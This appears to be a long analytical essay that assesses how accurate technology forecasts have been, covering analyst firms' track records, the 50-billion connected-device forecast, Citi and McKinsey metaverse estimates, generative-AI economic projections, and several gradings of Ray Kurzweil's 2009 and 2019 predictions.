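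The venture capital firm Icon Ventures concluded in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* that these predictions had held up "not that well." They are difficult to score precisely because a reviewer has to decide when a technology has reached the plateau and how to treat technologies that Gartner renamed, merged with others or dropped from the chart. Counting only those that stayed on the chart until they succeeded would make the record look much better than it was.

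The main message of the Hype Cycle is that people expect too much of new technologies at first, so a client who believes it should wait before buying whatever is at the peak. This suggests that analyst firms don't simply sell excitement. A company that sells advice can profit from caution as well as enthusiasm, provided that clients feel they need help telling which one is warranted.

### Firms that review their own forecasts

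In 2015, Campbell of the analyst firm Nucleus Research wrote that he had yet to see a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester. He challenged them to publish one and reported that his own firm had made 120 predictions over 12 years with 94.2% accuracy, which works out to 113 correct and seven wrong.

Campbell did not publish the 120 predictions with this figure or explain who had judged them. Readers therefore can't tell how many had a date and a threshold, whether partly correct predictions counted as correct, or how hard the predictions were. Campbell calls them "bold predictions", but most informed people expect a bold prediction to fail. If 94% came true, either Nucleus knew far more than everybody else or most of its predictions were safer than he suggests.

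Forrester and SiliconANGLE review their own predictions in public, though Forrester covers only a selection. SiliconANGLE explains its grades, which makes it easier for readers to dispute them. Gartner's subscriber reports have sometimes included a short look back at one earlier prediction that came true and one that did not. None of these gives a buyer the complete record, with a probability for each forecast, needed to measure calibration.

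Gartner told Tech Monitor that its analysts' work goes through "rigorous" peer review. Such review can catch weak arguments before publication, but it doesn't measure how often the forecasts come true. Renee Murphy, a Forrester analyst, described a looser process at her firm, where analysts are "pretty much left alone" to work out what will happen in their markets. She also said that groups forecast better than individuals, and that including people who know less about the subject helps. If she is right, leaving each market to its specialist is not the best way to produce accurate forecasts.

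### Forecasts as coordination and as cover

The technology chiefs who spoke to Tech Monitor mostly wanted something other than accuracy from forecasts, which is presumably why clients do not demand better records. One, a Gartner subscriber of several years, said that predictions gave useful background on large trends but were never specific enough to plan with. Murphy agreed that no technology chief should rely on analysts' predictions alone. Such clients lose little when a forecast is wrong, because they already treat it with caution.

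Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, sociologists who have studied Gartner and similar firms, offer a more positive account. They argue that analysts' forecasts and categories describe a market and also help buyers and suppliers form shared expectations about which technologies are coming and what to call them. In *The Business of Expectations* (2010), they call such firms "promissory organizations", and they develop the argument in their book *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016).

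Shared expectations are valuable when each company's best choice depends on what the others choose. If a hospital buys an unpopular records system, the supplier may stop updating it and few engineers may know how to maintain it. If Gartner forecasts that most hospitals will choose a certain kind of system, buyers have a reason to consider it and suppliers have a reason to build it. The forecast may then come true partly because Gartner made it. Clients pay partly for this shared expectation, so independent foresight is not the only measure of the forecast's value.

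This defense works best when the people who read a forecast also control the outcome. Hospitals and software companies together decide which records systems hospitals use. Marketers don't decide how often the public uses Google, so Gartner's search forecast could not be self-fulfilling in the same way, though it could persuade marketers to prepare for the same change at the same time.

Preparing for a shift to chatbots is costly if the shift doesn't happen. Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, complains of an "onslaught of dollars" from companies trying to appear in ChatGPT's answers. PPC Land reports that his study of searches on 41 websites found more American desktop searches on Amazon, Bing and YouTube than on ChatGPT, though marketers had neglected those sites by comparison. Google's share of these searches fell from 77.14% to 73.74% during 2025, but ChatGPT's share also shrank slightly.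 The number of searches on ChatGPT grew, so the total across the 41 sites must have grown faster. Gartner was only one of many telling marketers to prepare for chatbots, so it isn't solely responsible for this spending.

Coordination doesn't require overconfidence either. For many years, the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as ranges, and businesses could still plan around them. Gartner could have said search might fall by 5% to 25%, depending on what Apple did, and given everyone the same basis for discussion.

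A less flattering explanation is that managers buy forecasts to protect themselves from blame. A manager who spends money on a new technology because Gartner recommended it can point to Gartner if it fails, unlike one who relied on private judgment. The forecast has served this purpose once the company approves the budget. The evidence for this explanation is a few interviews, such as Greg Morley's, and Gartner's poll of its webinar audience.

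Suppliers may also try to influence the analyst research that their customers read. Shaun Le Geyt, technology chief at the charity Parkinson's UK, told Tech Monitor about a call from a company that was selling him cloud services at a previous job. He understood that the company would pass his comments to Gartner, where they might help shape a report on the market. He was uncomfortable and ended the call. This is one person's account, and Gartner did not respond to it specifically.

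If clients use a forecast for coordination, they can learn from it what competitors are likely to do even if it proves wrong, since the competitors have read it too. If a manager uses it as cover, the loss falls on whoever approves the budget, who sees the number without Antin's explanation that it depended on Apple.

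## Market-size forecasts for connected devices, the metaverse and generative AI

Kantrowitz could test Gartner's search forecast with simple arithmetic because the number of daily searches was roughly known. A forecast for a market that barely exists is harder to test. The forecaster has to choose which products to count, guess how many people will buy them, and decide whether to include sales that would have happened anyway. Each of these can change the forecast by billions of devices or trillions of dollars.

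### Fifty billion connected devices

Ericsson sells equipment to mobile phone networks, which earn more when more devices connect to them. In February 2010, its chief executive, Hans Vestberg, urged the telecom industry to pursue new sources of growth, and the company's press release, *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* (2010), put the number of devices to connect at 50 billion. Two months later, he repeated the company's "vision of 50 billion connections by 2020" to shareholders, according to a second press release, *CEO to shareholders* (2010), which included no calculation.

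In *The Internet of Things*, published by Cisco, Evans (2011) predicted 25 billion connected devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. Cisco's networking equipment would carry the extra traffic. Evans counted phones and computers, although the term Internet of Things (IoT) usually covers only other connected objects, such as electricity meters and cars. In 2012, IBM forecast a trillion connected devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016).

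Evans started from Forrester's estimate of 500 million devices in 2003. He combined it with a finding by researchers in China, based on routing data from 2001 to 2006, that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. Growth at that rate would give about 1.2 billion devices in 2010 and 4.6 billion in 2020. But Evans put the 2010 figure at 12.5 billion, about ten times as many, attributing the rise to smartphones and tablets and citing Cisco as the source. Doubling 12.5 billion every five years gives 25 billion in 2015 and 50 billion in 2020, so the forecast depends almost entirely on Cisco's own starting figure. Evans added that his numbers did not account for rapid advances in technology, which made 50 billion sound cautious.

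Cisco (2013) estimated that about 10 billion things were connected, fewer than it had reported for 2010, though "things" may be a narrower category than "devices". At the time, Cisco was telling business leaders to start transforming their organizations to get the most from connecting things.

Brookings' *Sketching out the Internet of Things trendline* collected figures from more than 30 sources and said many of them were guessed, copied from others or impossible to reproduce. The estimates for 2020 ran from 7.3 billion, which covered only consumer electronics, to 200 billion "online objects". Even those labeled simply "connected devices" ranged from 30 billion to 100 billion. The Brookings commentary noted that industry documents had "parroted" the 50 billion figure, sometimes without checking it, but then suggested that the figure looked credible because the industry was sticking to it.

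### Revisions and the outcome in 2020

By 2016 most forecasters had lowered their numbers. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) later put the actual total at 21.7 billion active devices, of which 11.7 billion were IoT devices and the rest phones and computers. The table compares each forecast with whichever of these two totals is closer to the forecast's own definition.

| Forecast for 2020 | Billions | Phones and computers included? | Actual, billions | Too high by |
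| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ericsson (2010) and Cisco (2011) | 50 | Yes | 21.7 | 130% |
| Evans, revised (2016) | 30 | Yes | 21.7 | 38% |
| IHS Markit (2016) | 30.7 | Yes | 21.7 | 41% |
| IDC (2016) | 28.1 | No | 11.7 | 140% |
| Gartner (2016) | 20.8 | No | 11.7 | 78% |

All four 2016 forecasts were too high, even though they looked only four years ahead. The definitions don't match exactly, so the percentages are rough, and IoT Analytics also sells market research. But Ericsson's own count for early 2020 was similar, at nearly 23 billion.

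Hunn, a wireless technology blogger, explains in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* that Ericsson's original forecast of 50 billion connected devices included about 20 billion with their own mobile network connection. Ericsson cut that part to just over 1 billion after concluding that most devices would connect through a shared gateway, using Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or something similar. According to Hunn, the change attracted little attention because Ericsson kept the total at around 50 billion. Mobile operators, who were Ericsson's customers, had hoped to earn about a dollar a month from each device, so the cut removed roughly $240 billion a year in hoped-for revenue.

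*Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* (Rogerson, 2020) reports that when asked why 2020 had turned out so differently, Ericsson's strategic marketing manager, Stephen Carson, said that 50 billion had been a "vision", not a prediction. The vision assumed that nearly everyone would have about ten connected devices, which Carson said had come true in many rich countries but not in Africa and other poorer places. Like Duncan's defense of Gartner's planning assumptions, this explanation came after the number had already had its effect. Vestberg had presented the figure to shareholders as one of the industry's growth opportunities.

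### Why the number lasted

Evans was surprised that people still quoted the 50 billion figure after he had dropped it. He told IEEE Spectrum that people tend to "latch onto numbers that seem really hard to fathom". His explanation fits the attention that Gartner's search forecast received, and it implies that people would have quoted a lower, more accurate figure less often.

Counting methods could also produce high numbers. Many firms estimate the installed base, or the number of devices in use, by taking manufacturers' sales, subtracting a share for devices that people replace or throw away, and adding the total from earlier years. But a device with an internet chip isn't necessarily online. Bill Morelli of IHS Markit estimated that people switch on 90% of communications devices but connect perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars. By that estimate, an analyst who counted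 every such car gadget sold would get about twice the number connected.

Self-interest probably contributed as well. Janna Anderson of Elon University helped survey more than 1,600 experts in 2013 and found that people who marketed the technology, or whose income depended on enthusiasm for it, were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions. They may have been sincere, since people who believe in a technology tend to take jobs selling it.

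Peter Middleton of Gartner defended the forecasts as a help to companies and investors deciding whether to enter a market, and Vernon Turner of IDC preferred to treat them as a signal about direction. The forecast of 50 billion was right about direction, because the number of connected devices has kept growing. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* counts 22.3 billion IoT connections at the end of 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion for 2031. But a company deciding how many chips to make for 2020 also needed an accurate quantity, and a forecast about a decade early would have left it with a lot of unsold stock.

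Later forecasts of the same market were much better, though updating didn't always improve them. In November 2020 Ericsson expected IoT connections to grow from 12.6 billion to 26.9 billion by 2026, according to Telcommunicator (2020), a blog that summarized the report. Steady growth between those figures would have produced about 23.7 billion by the end of 2025, 6% above Ericsson's later count. IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion for 2025 in 2018, then raised this to 30.9 billion in 2020, citing growth in China and sales of smart home devices. In 2025 the firm expected 21.1 billion by the end of the year, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), so its 2018 forecast was almost exactly right and its 2020 forecast was 46% too high.

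### How Citi and McKinsey sized the metaverse

The largest metaverse forecasts came from banks. Citi GPS's *Metaverse and Money* (2022) put the "total addressable market" at $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, with about five billion users. A total addressable market is the most that sellers could earn if they won every possible customer, not a forecast of sales. Citi's definition covered phones, PCs and game consoles as well as virtual reality headsets, and its analysts included all internet-related revenue plus revenue from physical activities the metaverse would displace.

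A grid in Citi's *Life, the Metaverse and Everything* (2022) shows how little information went into such a figure. It multiplies three numbers:

metaverse market = world GDP × digital share of GDP × metaverse share of the digital economy

Citi took world GDP in 2030 to be $127.9 trillion, based on International Monetary Fund data. It tried digital shares of GDP from 15% to 30%, guided by an outside estimate of 24.3% for 2025, and metaverse shares of the digital economy from 10% to 50%. The results ran from $1.9 trillion to $19.2 trillion. If the digital share is 25%, reaching $8 trillion to $13 trillion requires the metaverse to take between a quarter and two fifths of the digital economy. The result depends most on the metaverse's share, for which Citi chose a set of scenarios without any data on how people were using virtual worlds.

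McKinsey instead added up estimates for separate uses. Its full report gave a range of $4 trillion to $5 trillion. In the press release, McKinsey (2022) wrote that the metaverse had "the potential to grow up to $5 trillion in value by 2030" and quoted the top of the range for each use: $2.6 trillion for e-commerce, $270 billion for virtual learning, $206 billion for advertising and $125 billion for gaming. These four total $3.2 trillion, and e-commerce alone is more than half of the $5 trillion.

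E-commerce's large share of the forecast matters because shopping in a virtual world mostly replaces shopping elsewhere. Somebody who buys shoes in a virtual store instead of on a website adds to the metaverse's total without adding much to the economy. A retailer may still care about the switch, since it could lose the sale to a competitor, but the forecast measures how much business might move, not how much wealth the technology would create.

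The wording also means that no smaller result, even zero, could contradict the estimate of a "potential" of "up to $5 trillion". McKinsey's November slides, *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022), changed the claim to "may reach $5 trillion by 2030", which a smaller result would not contradict either.

### What the forecast helped to sell

Those slides were subtitled "Separating 'hype' from reality". They opened with the $5 trillion figure, described the uses that McKinsey was mapping in its "client work", and ended with advice to act now and a list of steps from setting goals to scaling up. On a web page promoting the original report, McKinsey (2022) called the metaverse "too big for companies to ignore". In a January 2023 guide for chief executives, it conceded that the future was "far from certain" but still told companies to start small and plan for a larger commitment. That May it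 estimated the opportunity in tourism at $20 billion. Nobody outside the firm knows how much consulting work this brought in.

McKinsey also cited more than $120 billion of investment in 2022, over twice the total for 2021. Its slides show that $90 billion to $100 billion of this was mergers and acquisitions, and only $5 billion to $10 billion was venture capital and private equity. Most of the mergers and acquisitions figure is probably Microsoft's planned $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, a games publisher whose main attraction was its existing games. *Building synthetic worlds* (Jacobides, Candelon and colleagues, 2023) reports that venture capital and private equity investment in the metaverse fell from $16 billion in 2021 to about $6 billion in 2022, so investors looking for new companies to back were leaving in the same year that McKinsey's total more than doubled.

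Jacobides and colleagues interviewed 27 people, mostly managers at companies involved in the metaverse, and analyzed more than 200,000 tweets. They found that companies and investors were enthusiastic while ordinary users were neutral or negative. They argue that figures such as Citi's made investors afraid of missing out, and that advisers saw the metaverse as a way to win new business. Four of the five researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, a competitor of McKinsey, which gives them inside knowledge of consulting but also a reason to welcome a rival's mistake.

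The large forecasts can't have started the boom, though. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 and renamed itself Meta in 2021, before Citi and McKinsey published theirs. Its growth had stalled, and large technology companies feared that a rival would control the next platform as Apple and Google controlled phones. An executive at a major retailer told the researchers that most companies had moved early because they were "afraid of being displaced". The forecasts more likely gave such companies a figure to justify a decision they already wanted to make.

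### The metaverse in 2026

In 2022, Gartner forecast that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend an hour a day in the metaverse and 30% of organizations would have products and services "ready for metaverse". It didn't specify how to judge readiness. Gartner also cautioned clients against investing heavily in any particular metaverse, which was good advice but got far less attention than the forecast about daily use.

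The forecast implied about two billion users, a quarter of the world's population. Roblox, a platform of user-made games that Jacobides and colleagues count as part of the metaverse, reported about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, who spent nearly three hours a day on it. Roblox is a big business, but it has less than a tenth of the users the forecast implied. Counting other online games would narrow the gap, but people were already playing them in 2022, so a forecast that included them would partly have described the present.

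Platforms built specifically for the metaverse did worse. Meta's Horizon Worlds fell well short of its target of 500,000 users by the end of 2022. A widely quoted count gave Decentraland, one of the best-funded virtual worlds, only 38 daily users. Decentraland disputed the count because it included only people who made a blockchain transaction that day, and put the real number at about 8,000. Both numbers are far below the scale Citi forecast.

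Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and virtual worlds, lost $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. It lost another $4.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was cutting 10% of the division's roughly 15,000 staff. These losses don't measure how many people use the products, and some of the money went to smart glasses. But they show that Meta, which had a strong incentive to make the forecasts come true and more money to spend on it than almost any other company, hadn't yet found enough paying customers to cover the division's costs.

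McKinsey's and Citi's metaverse estimates are for 2030, so they can't be checked against actual results yet. The metaverse would have to grow faster than any previous consumer technology to reach $5 trillion by then.

### Three estimates of what generative AI is worth

A year after its metaverse report, McKinsey published *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), about systems that produce text, images or code. It estimated that 63 uses of the technology, in areas such as customer service and software engineering, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. World GDP was then about $100 trillion. The estimate assumes that companies adopt each use but doesn't give a date for this. McKinsey separately forecast that generative AI could raise annual growth in labor productivity, or output per hour worked, by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points through 2040.

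In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that about two thirds of American jobs were exposed to AI, and that AI could do a quarter to a half of the work in most of those. They expected workers to spend the time saved on other productive tasks, raising world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years.

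Daron Acemoglu (2024), an economist at MIT, got a much smaller answer in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. His method relies on a standard result that, for small changes:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

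Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. Acemoglu assumed that automating them would be profitable within ten years in only 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Two experiments with AI assistants found average labor savings of about 27%. Labor is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thought this was probably still too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and lowered it to 0.53%. He estimated that GDP would rise by around 1% over the same period.

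| Estimate | What it measures | Size | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey | Yearly value of 63 uses, worldwide | $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion | No date |
| Goldman Sachs | Rise in world GDP | 7% | Ten years |
| Acemoglu | Rise in American TFP | At most 0.66% | Ten years |

Most of the gap between Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu comes from how much work they expect AI to do, and how soon. If every exposed task in Acemoglu's calculation became profitable to automate, the gain would be 2.9% instead of 0.66%. He assumes that only 23% will, based on a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and a custom system for each workplace. Chatbots need neither, so the share could easily be higher for office work. His calculation also leaves out new products and any scientific discoveries that AI makes possible, which the most enthusiastic AI forecasters think will matter most.

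Goldman Sachs had to assume that workers would find equally productive uses for the time they saved, and that companies would reorganize quickly enough to let them. As a bank that advises on technology deals and share sales, it benefits from optimism about AI. Acemoglu does not sell advice to companies adopting AI, but he was already a prominent critic of the technology industry, which may have biased him toward a low estimate.

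### What companies and workers report

The best evidence so far suggests that the gains have come slowly. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone.

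McKinsey's own *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. In the 2025 survey, most companies that reported an effect attributed less than 5% of their profit to AI.

The survey doesn't refute the $4.4 trillion estimate, because the estimate has no date and covers potential value. Profit is also an imperfect measure of the benefit. If claims handling becomes cheaper for every insurer and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers gain but profits don't change. But the survey does show that the estimate was a poor guide to what a typical company would earn in the first three years, which is what an executive reading it in 2023 most wanted to know.

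McKinsey deserves credit for publishing a number that is hard to reconcile with its earlier one, though doing so doesn't necessarily hurt its business. AI's large potential was a reason to hire consultants in 2023, and a company that still hasn't profited from AI in 2026 has a reason to ask them what it is doing wrong.

It is also too early to call Goldman Sachs's forecast wrong. The bank's economists wrote in November 2023 that AI would begin to have a measurable effect on American GDP in 2027. Results so far look closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to Goldman's, but both cover ten years, and neither puts most of the gain at the start.

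### Forecasts that proved too low

A famous consultancy forecast about a new technology was far too low. In the usual story, AT&T asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones Americans would be using by 2000. McKinsey answered about 900,000, and AT&T stayed out of the business. The actual figure was about 109 million.

The popular story about McKinsey's mobile-phone forecast is weakly sourced. Most versions seem to go back to an October 1999 survey of telecommunications in *The Economist*, which appeared nearly twenty years after the forecast and cited no document. *The Economist* gave 900,000 as the forecast for the whole world, and later versions changed this to the United States. Without the original study, readers can't tell what price McKinsey assumed or whether 900,000 was its central estimate. The story is probably true in outline, since early phones were heavy and expensive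 and many people thought they would remain a niche product. But it is too poorly documented to be treated as evidence equal to the device forecasts.

If the account is true, the circumstances may explain the direction of the error. AT&T was paying for private advice on whether to enter a market, whereas McKinsey gave its metaverse estimate away to attract readers. A consultant advising one client on a large investment may gain more from caution than from enthusiasm.

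Better-documented underestimates exist, though they are smaller or less famous. Hunn put Ericsson's revised forecast for objects with their own mobile connection at about 1.3 billion, and Carson reported 1.7 billion in January 2020. McKinsey's 2023 report on generative AI gave 2045 as the midpoint of its estimate for when machines could do half of today's work activities, roughly a decade earlier than it had previously estimated. The firm had also named 2027 as the first year in which software might understand language as well as the median person, but in 2023 it concluded that software already did. McKinsey therefore underestimated language models in the same few years that it overestimated virtual worlds.

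Companies that buy technology also make both mistakes. When Meta reported the $4.03 billion loss at Reality Labs, it also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs", referring to computing power for AI.

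## Paid futurists and the scoring of Ray Kurzweil

McKinsey and Gartner sell projects, research and conferences as well as forecasts, whereas a professional futurist mostly sells a reputation for foresight. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is one of the best-known futurists. In 1999 he published well over a hundred forecasts about life in 2009 and 2019, and graders have since put his accuracy at 86%, a little under half, and 7%.

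### What futurists sell

Futurists speak at conferences and companies, write books and teach courses. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the former *Scientific American* editor John Rennie, mentions Kurzweil's "very impressive speaker fees" but gives no amounts. It reports that Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded in California with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training and $25,000 for a ten-week graduate course on technologies that improve exponentially.

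A conference organiser can tell the same day whether the audience enjoyed a talk, but may wait ten years to learn whether its forecasts were right. Until then, buyers mostly have the speaker's own account of their record. Patrick Dixon, whose website is full of endorsements, wrote in 2015 that his 1998 book *Futurewise* had "stood the test of time for more than 17 years". Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked at Google, later graded the book and found that 10% of its checkable forecasts had come true. Apart from Kurzweil's own, the detailed checks of his record also came from outsiders with no talks or courses to sell.

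Kurzweil is known for his inventions as well as his forecasts. He invented the first scanner that could read any typeface, used it in a reading machine for blind people, and won the US National Medal of Technology. He bases his forecasts on what he calls the "law of accelerating returns", the idea that computing and other information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Many futurists avoid dates, so he deserves some credit for making his forecasts easy to check.

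### Kurzweil's own grade

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 forecasts for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. Diamandis later repeated this figure in an article, describing the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", although they came from one book and concerned one year. Kurzweil was still quoting 86% in an interview with Fortune (2017). When the interviewer asked for a forecast that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

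Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 forecasts in the same book and graded 102 of them (94%) as correct or essentially correct. The text hadn't changed, so the total must depend on how a reader divides it into separate forecasts.

Kurzweil called a forecast "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next year or two. He argued that his forecasts were for decades rather than exact years, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. His example is a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in conversation. If one first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil says his own vision of the future will still have been essentially correct.

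This has some merit, because a prediction that comes true four years late is more informative than a prediction that the event will never happen. But Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, so by his own standard a few years matter.

Some of Kurzweil's grades also depend on generous readings. He graded as "correct" his forecast that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, partly because most image sensors used them. He also cites an estimate that one of the main kinds of 3D chip would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, which is hardly common. He graded his forecast that people would create most text by dictation as "partially correct", although he admitted that they did not.

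Kurzweil complains that his critics pick out his failures, and he has a point. One of them listed five false forecasts and three accurate ones, and ignored the rest. Grading every forecast is the right response, but someone other than the forecaster should do it.

### What volunteers found

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence. Nine volunteers graded 172 statements about 2009 from the same book as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

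Both groups put Kurzweil's accuracy far below 86%, but Armstrong still thought a true rate of 30% was much better than chance, because the forecasts were specific and most specific claims about the future turn out false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later called the forecasts "surprisingly good" and Kurzweil's assessment of them "very inaccurate". These judgments are compatible because a forecaster can know more about the future than most people and still greatly overestimate how much he knows.

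In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts. This time 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, giving 3,078 grades in all. About 24% were true or weakly true, about 65% were false or weakly false, and half were plainly false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they graded false, including the forecast that virtual touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". The forecast that an underclass would still exist had the best average grade.

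Kurzweil wrote both sets of forecasts at the same time with the same method, so the drop from 42% to 24% suggests that his accuracy falls quickly as he forecasts further ahead. Exponential forecasts are especially prone to this. If a forecast assumes that a technology doubles every 18 months but it actually doubles every two years, the forecast is about three times too high after ten years and about ten times too high after twenty.

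### How Luu arrived at 7%

Luu graded the list that Diamandis had linked to in support of the 86%, a Wikipedia summary of Kurzweil's forecasts, using the version online when Diamandis's article appeared. The list covers several books and dates, and most of its entries are about 2019. Luu left out entries that were too vague to judge and found that four of the remaining 59 (7%) had come true. Counting as successes a few entries whose exclusion is debatable would make it seven of 62 (11%).

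Luu graded the forecasts as written, so a forecast that several things would happen was correct only if all of them did. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would use personal computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books". Only the book-sized ones existed, so Luu marked the forecast wrong. Kurzweil had graded a similar forecast "essentially correct".

According to Luu, so many of the forecasts failed because Kurzweil expected exponential and accelerating growth in almost every field. Luu adds that Kurzweil tended to round figures up to fit this idea. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rate at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and says much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries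 catching up. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date for gains of more than a year every year to 2029.

### One forecast through three gradings

Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard communicate by short-distance wireless.

Kurzweil graded this prediction as correct, writing that cables were disappearing and that he had never claimed they were already gone. Armstrong, who graded ten forecasts himself before recruiting volunteers, called it weakly true because wireless devices had spread, even though his own office was full of cables. Some forum readers thought he was being generous, since nearly all displays still needed a cable. Luu marked it wrong, writing that cables hadn't come close to disappearing even in 2022.

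They disagree mainly about what "are disappearing" means. If it means that some people use fewer cables, Kurzweil was right, but almost anyone who made that forecast in 1999 would have been right too. If it means that cables are nearly gone, he was badly wrong. The sentence about displays and printers makes the stronger reading more natural, since it describes wireless as the normal way to connect them. Armstrong's grade seems fairest to me as a description of 2009, but a buyer of the forecast who planned to sell cables or wireless keyboards would have needed to know what share of devices would be wireless, and Kurzweil didn't give one.

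### Why the grades differ so much

| Grading | Forecasts | Year forecast | Near misses | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's own, 2010 | 147 from one book | 2009 | Count if a few years late | 86% |
| LessWrong volunteers, 2013 | 172 from the same book | 2009 | Count as "weakly true" | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same 172 | 2009 | Count as "weakly true" | 30% |
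| LessWrong volunteers, 2020 | 105 from the same book | 2019 | Count as "weakly true" | About 24% |
| Luu's, 2022 | 59 from a Wikipedia list | Mostly 2019 | Don't count | 7% |

The 86% and the 7% therefore describe different sets of forecasts, and the fairest comparison with Luu's figure is the volunteers' 24%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from partial credit and how each grader divided the text.

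Suppose each forecast makes five claims, and each claim has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Grading the claims one at a time gives an accuracy of 60%, while counting a forecast as correct only if all five claims are right gives 8% (0.6 to the fifth power). Real claims within a forecast tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual difference would be smaller, but it could still be large.

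Splitting a forecast into separate predictions can also raise a forecaster's score. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, pointed out that it treated "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" as two predictions. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil thus scored 50% on roads because he correctly predicted that most local roads would stay conventional.

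Luu argues that even the volunteers' results overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. In the 2020 data, 12% of the individual grades were "true", but only three of the 105 statements (3%) had an average grade that rounds to "true". However, averaging pulls grades toward the middle of the scale. If four volunteers grade a statement "true" and a fifth grades it "false", the average is "weakly true". Averaging also leaves only 32 statements (30%) rated "false", although half of the individual grades were "false", so 3% is no better a summary than 12%. Luu's criticism of the 2013 data is stronger. The volunteers chose which statements to grade and produced only about three grades for each, so a few people's opinions could easily have changed the result.

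Everybody who graded the forecasts knew whose they were. Another comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* lists reasons why such graders might disagree, including that volunteers may not know how far a new technology has spread and that Kurzweil may overestimate its spread. Kurzweil also had a financial interest in the result, since Singularity University and his speaking fees depended on his reputation. That doesn't prove he graded dishonestly, because people with no money at stake are also generous to their own forecasts. But almost every doubtful reading in his assessment favors him.

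### Other futurists, and the problem of choosing them

Luu tried to grade everyone on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid picking people already famous for being right or wrong. Several couldn't be graded because they had made few or no checkable forecasts. The physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", scored 3% on *Visions* (1997). Luu stopped grading somewhere in the middle of the book and excluded everything that Kaku said "may" happen.

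Dixon's 10% was the best score on the list. He correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. A forecaster has to predict how people will respond to a trend as well as the trend itself.

Nobody on the list did well, so Luu added some people remembered for good forecasts. The programmer Steve Yegge, who made nine forecasts about the software industry in 2004, scored about 50% and thought readers had graded him too generously. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his resolved bets.

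This comparison is much weaker than the first. Luu admits that choosing people from memory introduces bias, because people remember forecasters who were right. Yegge mostly made forecasts five to ten years ahead in his own industry, while Kurzweil's ranged from medicine to warfare. Caplan mostly bets against other people's extreme claims, once at odds of 1 to 100, so his perfect record is weak evidence that he could foresee a big change. Luu was also the only grader, and didn't look up a few of Kurzweil's forecasts because the overall score was already so low.

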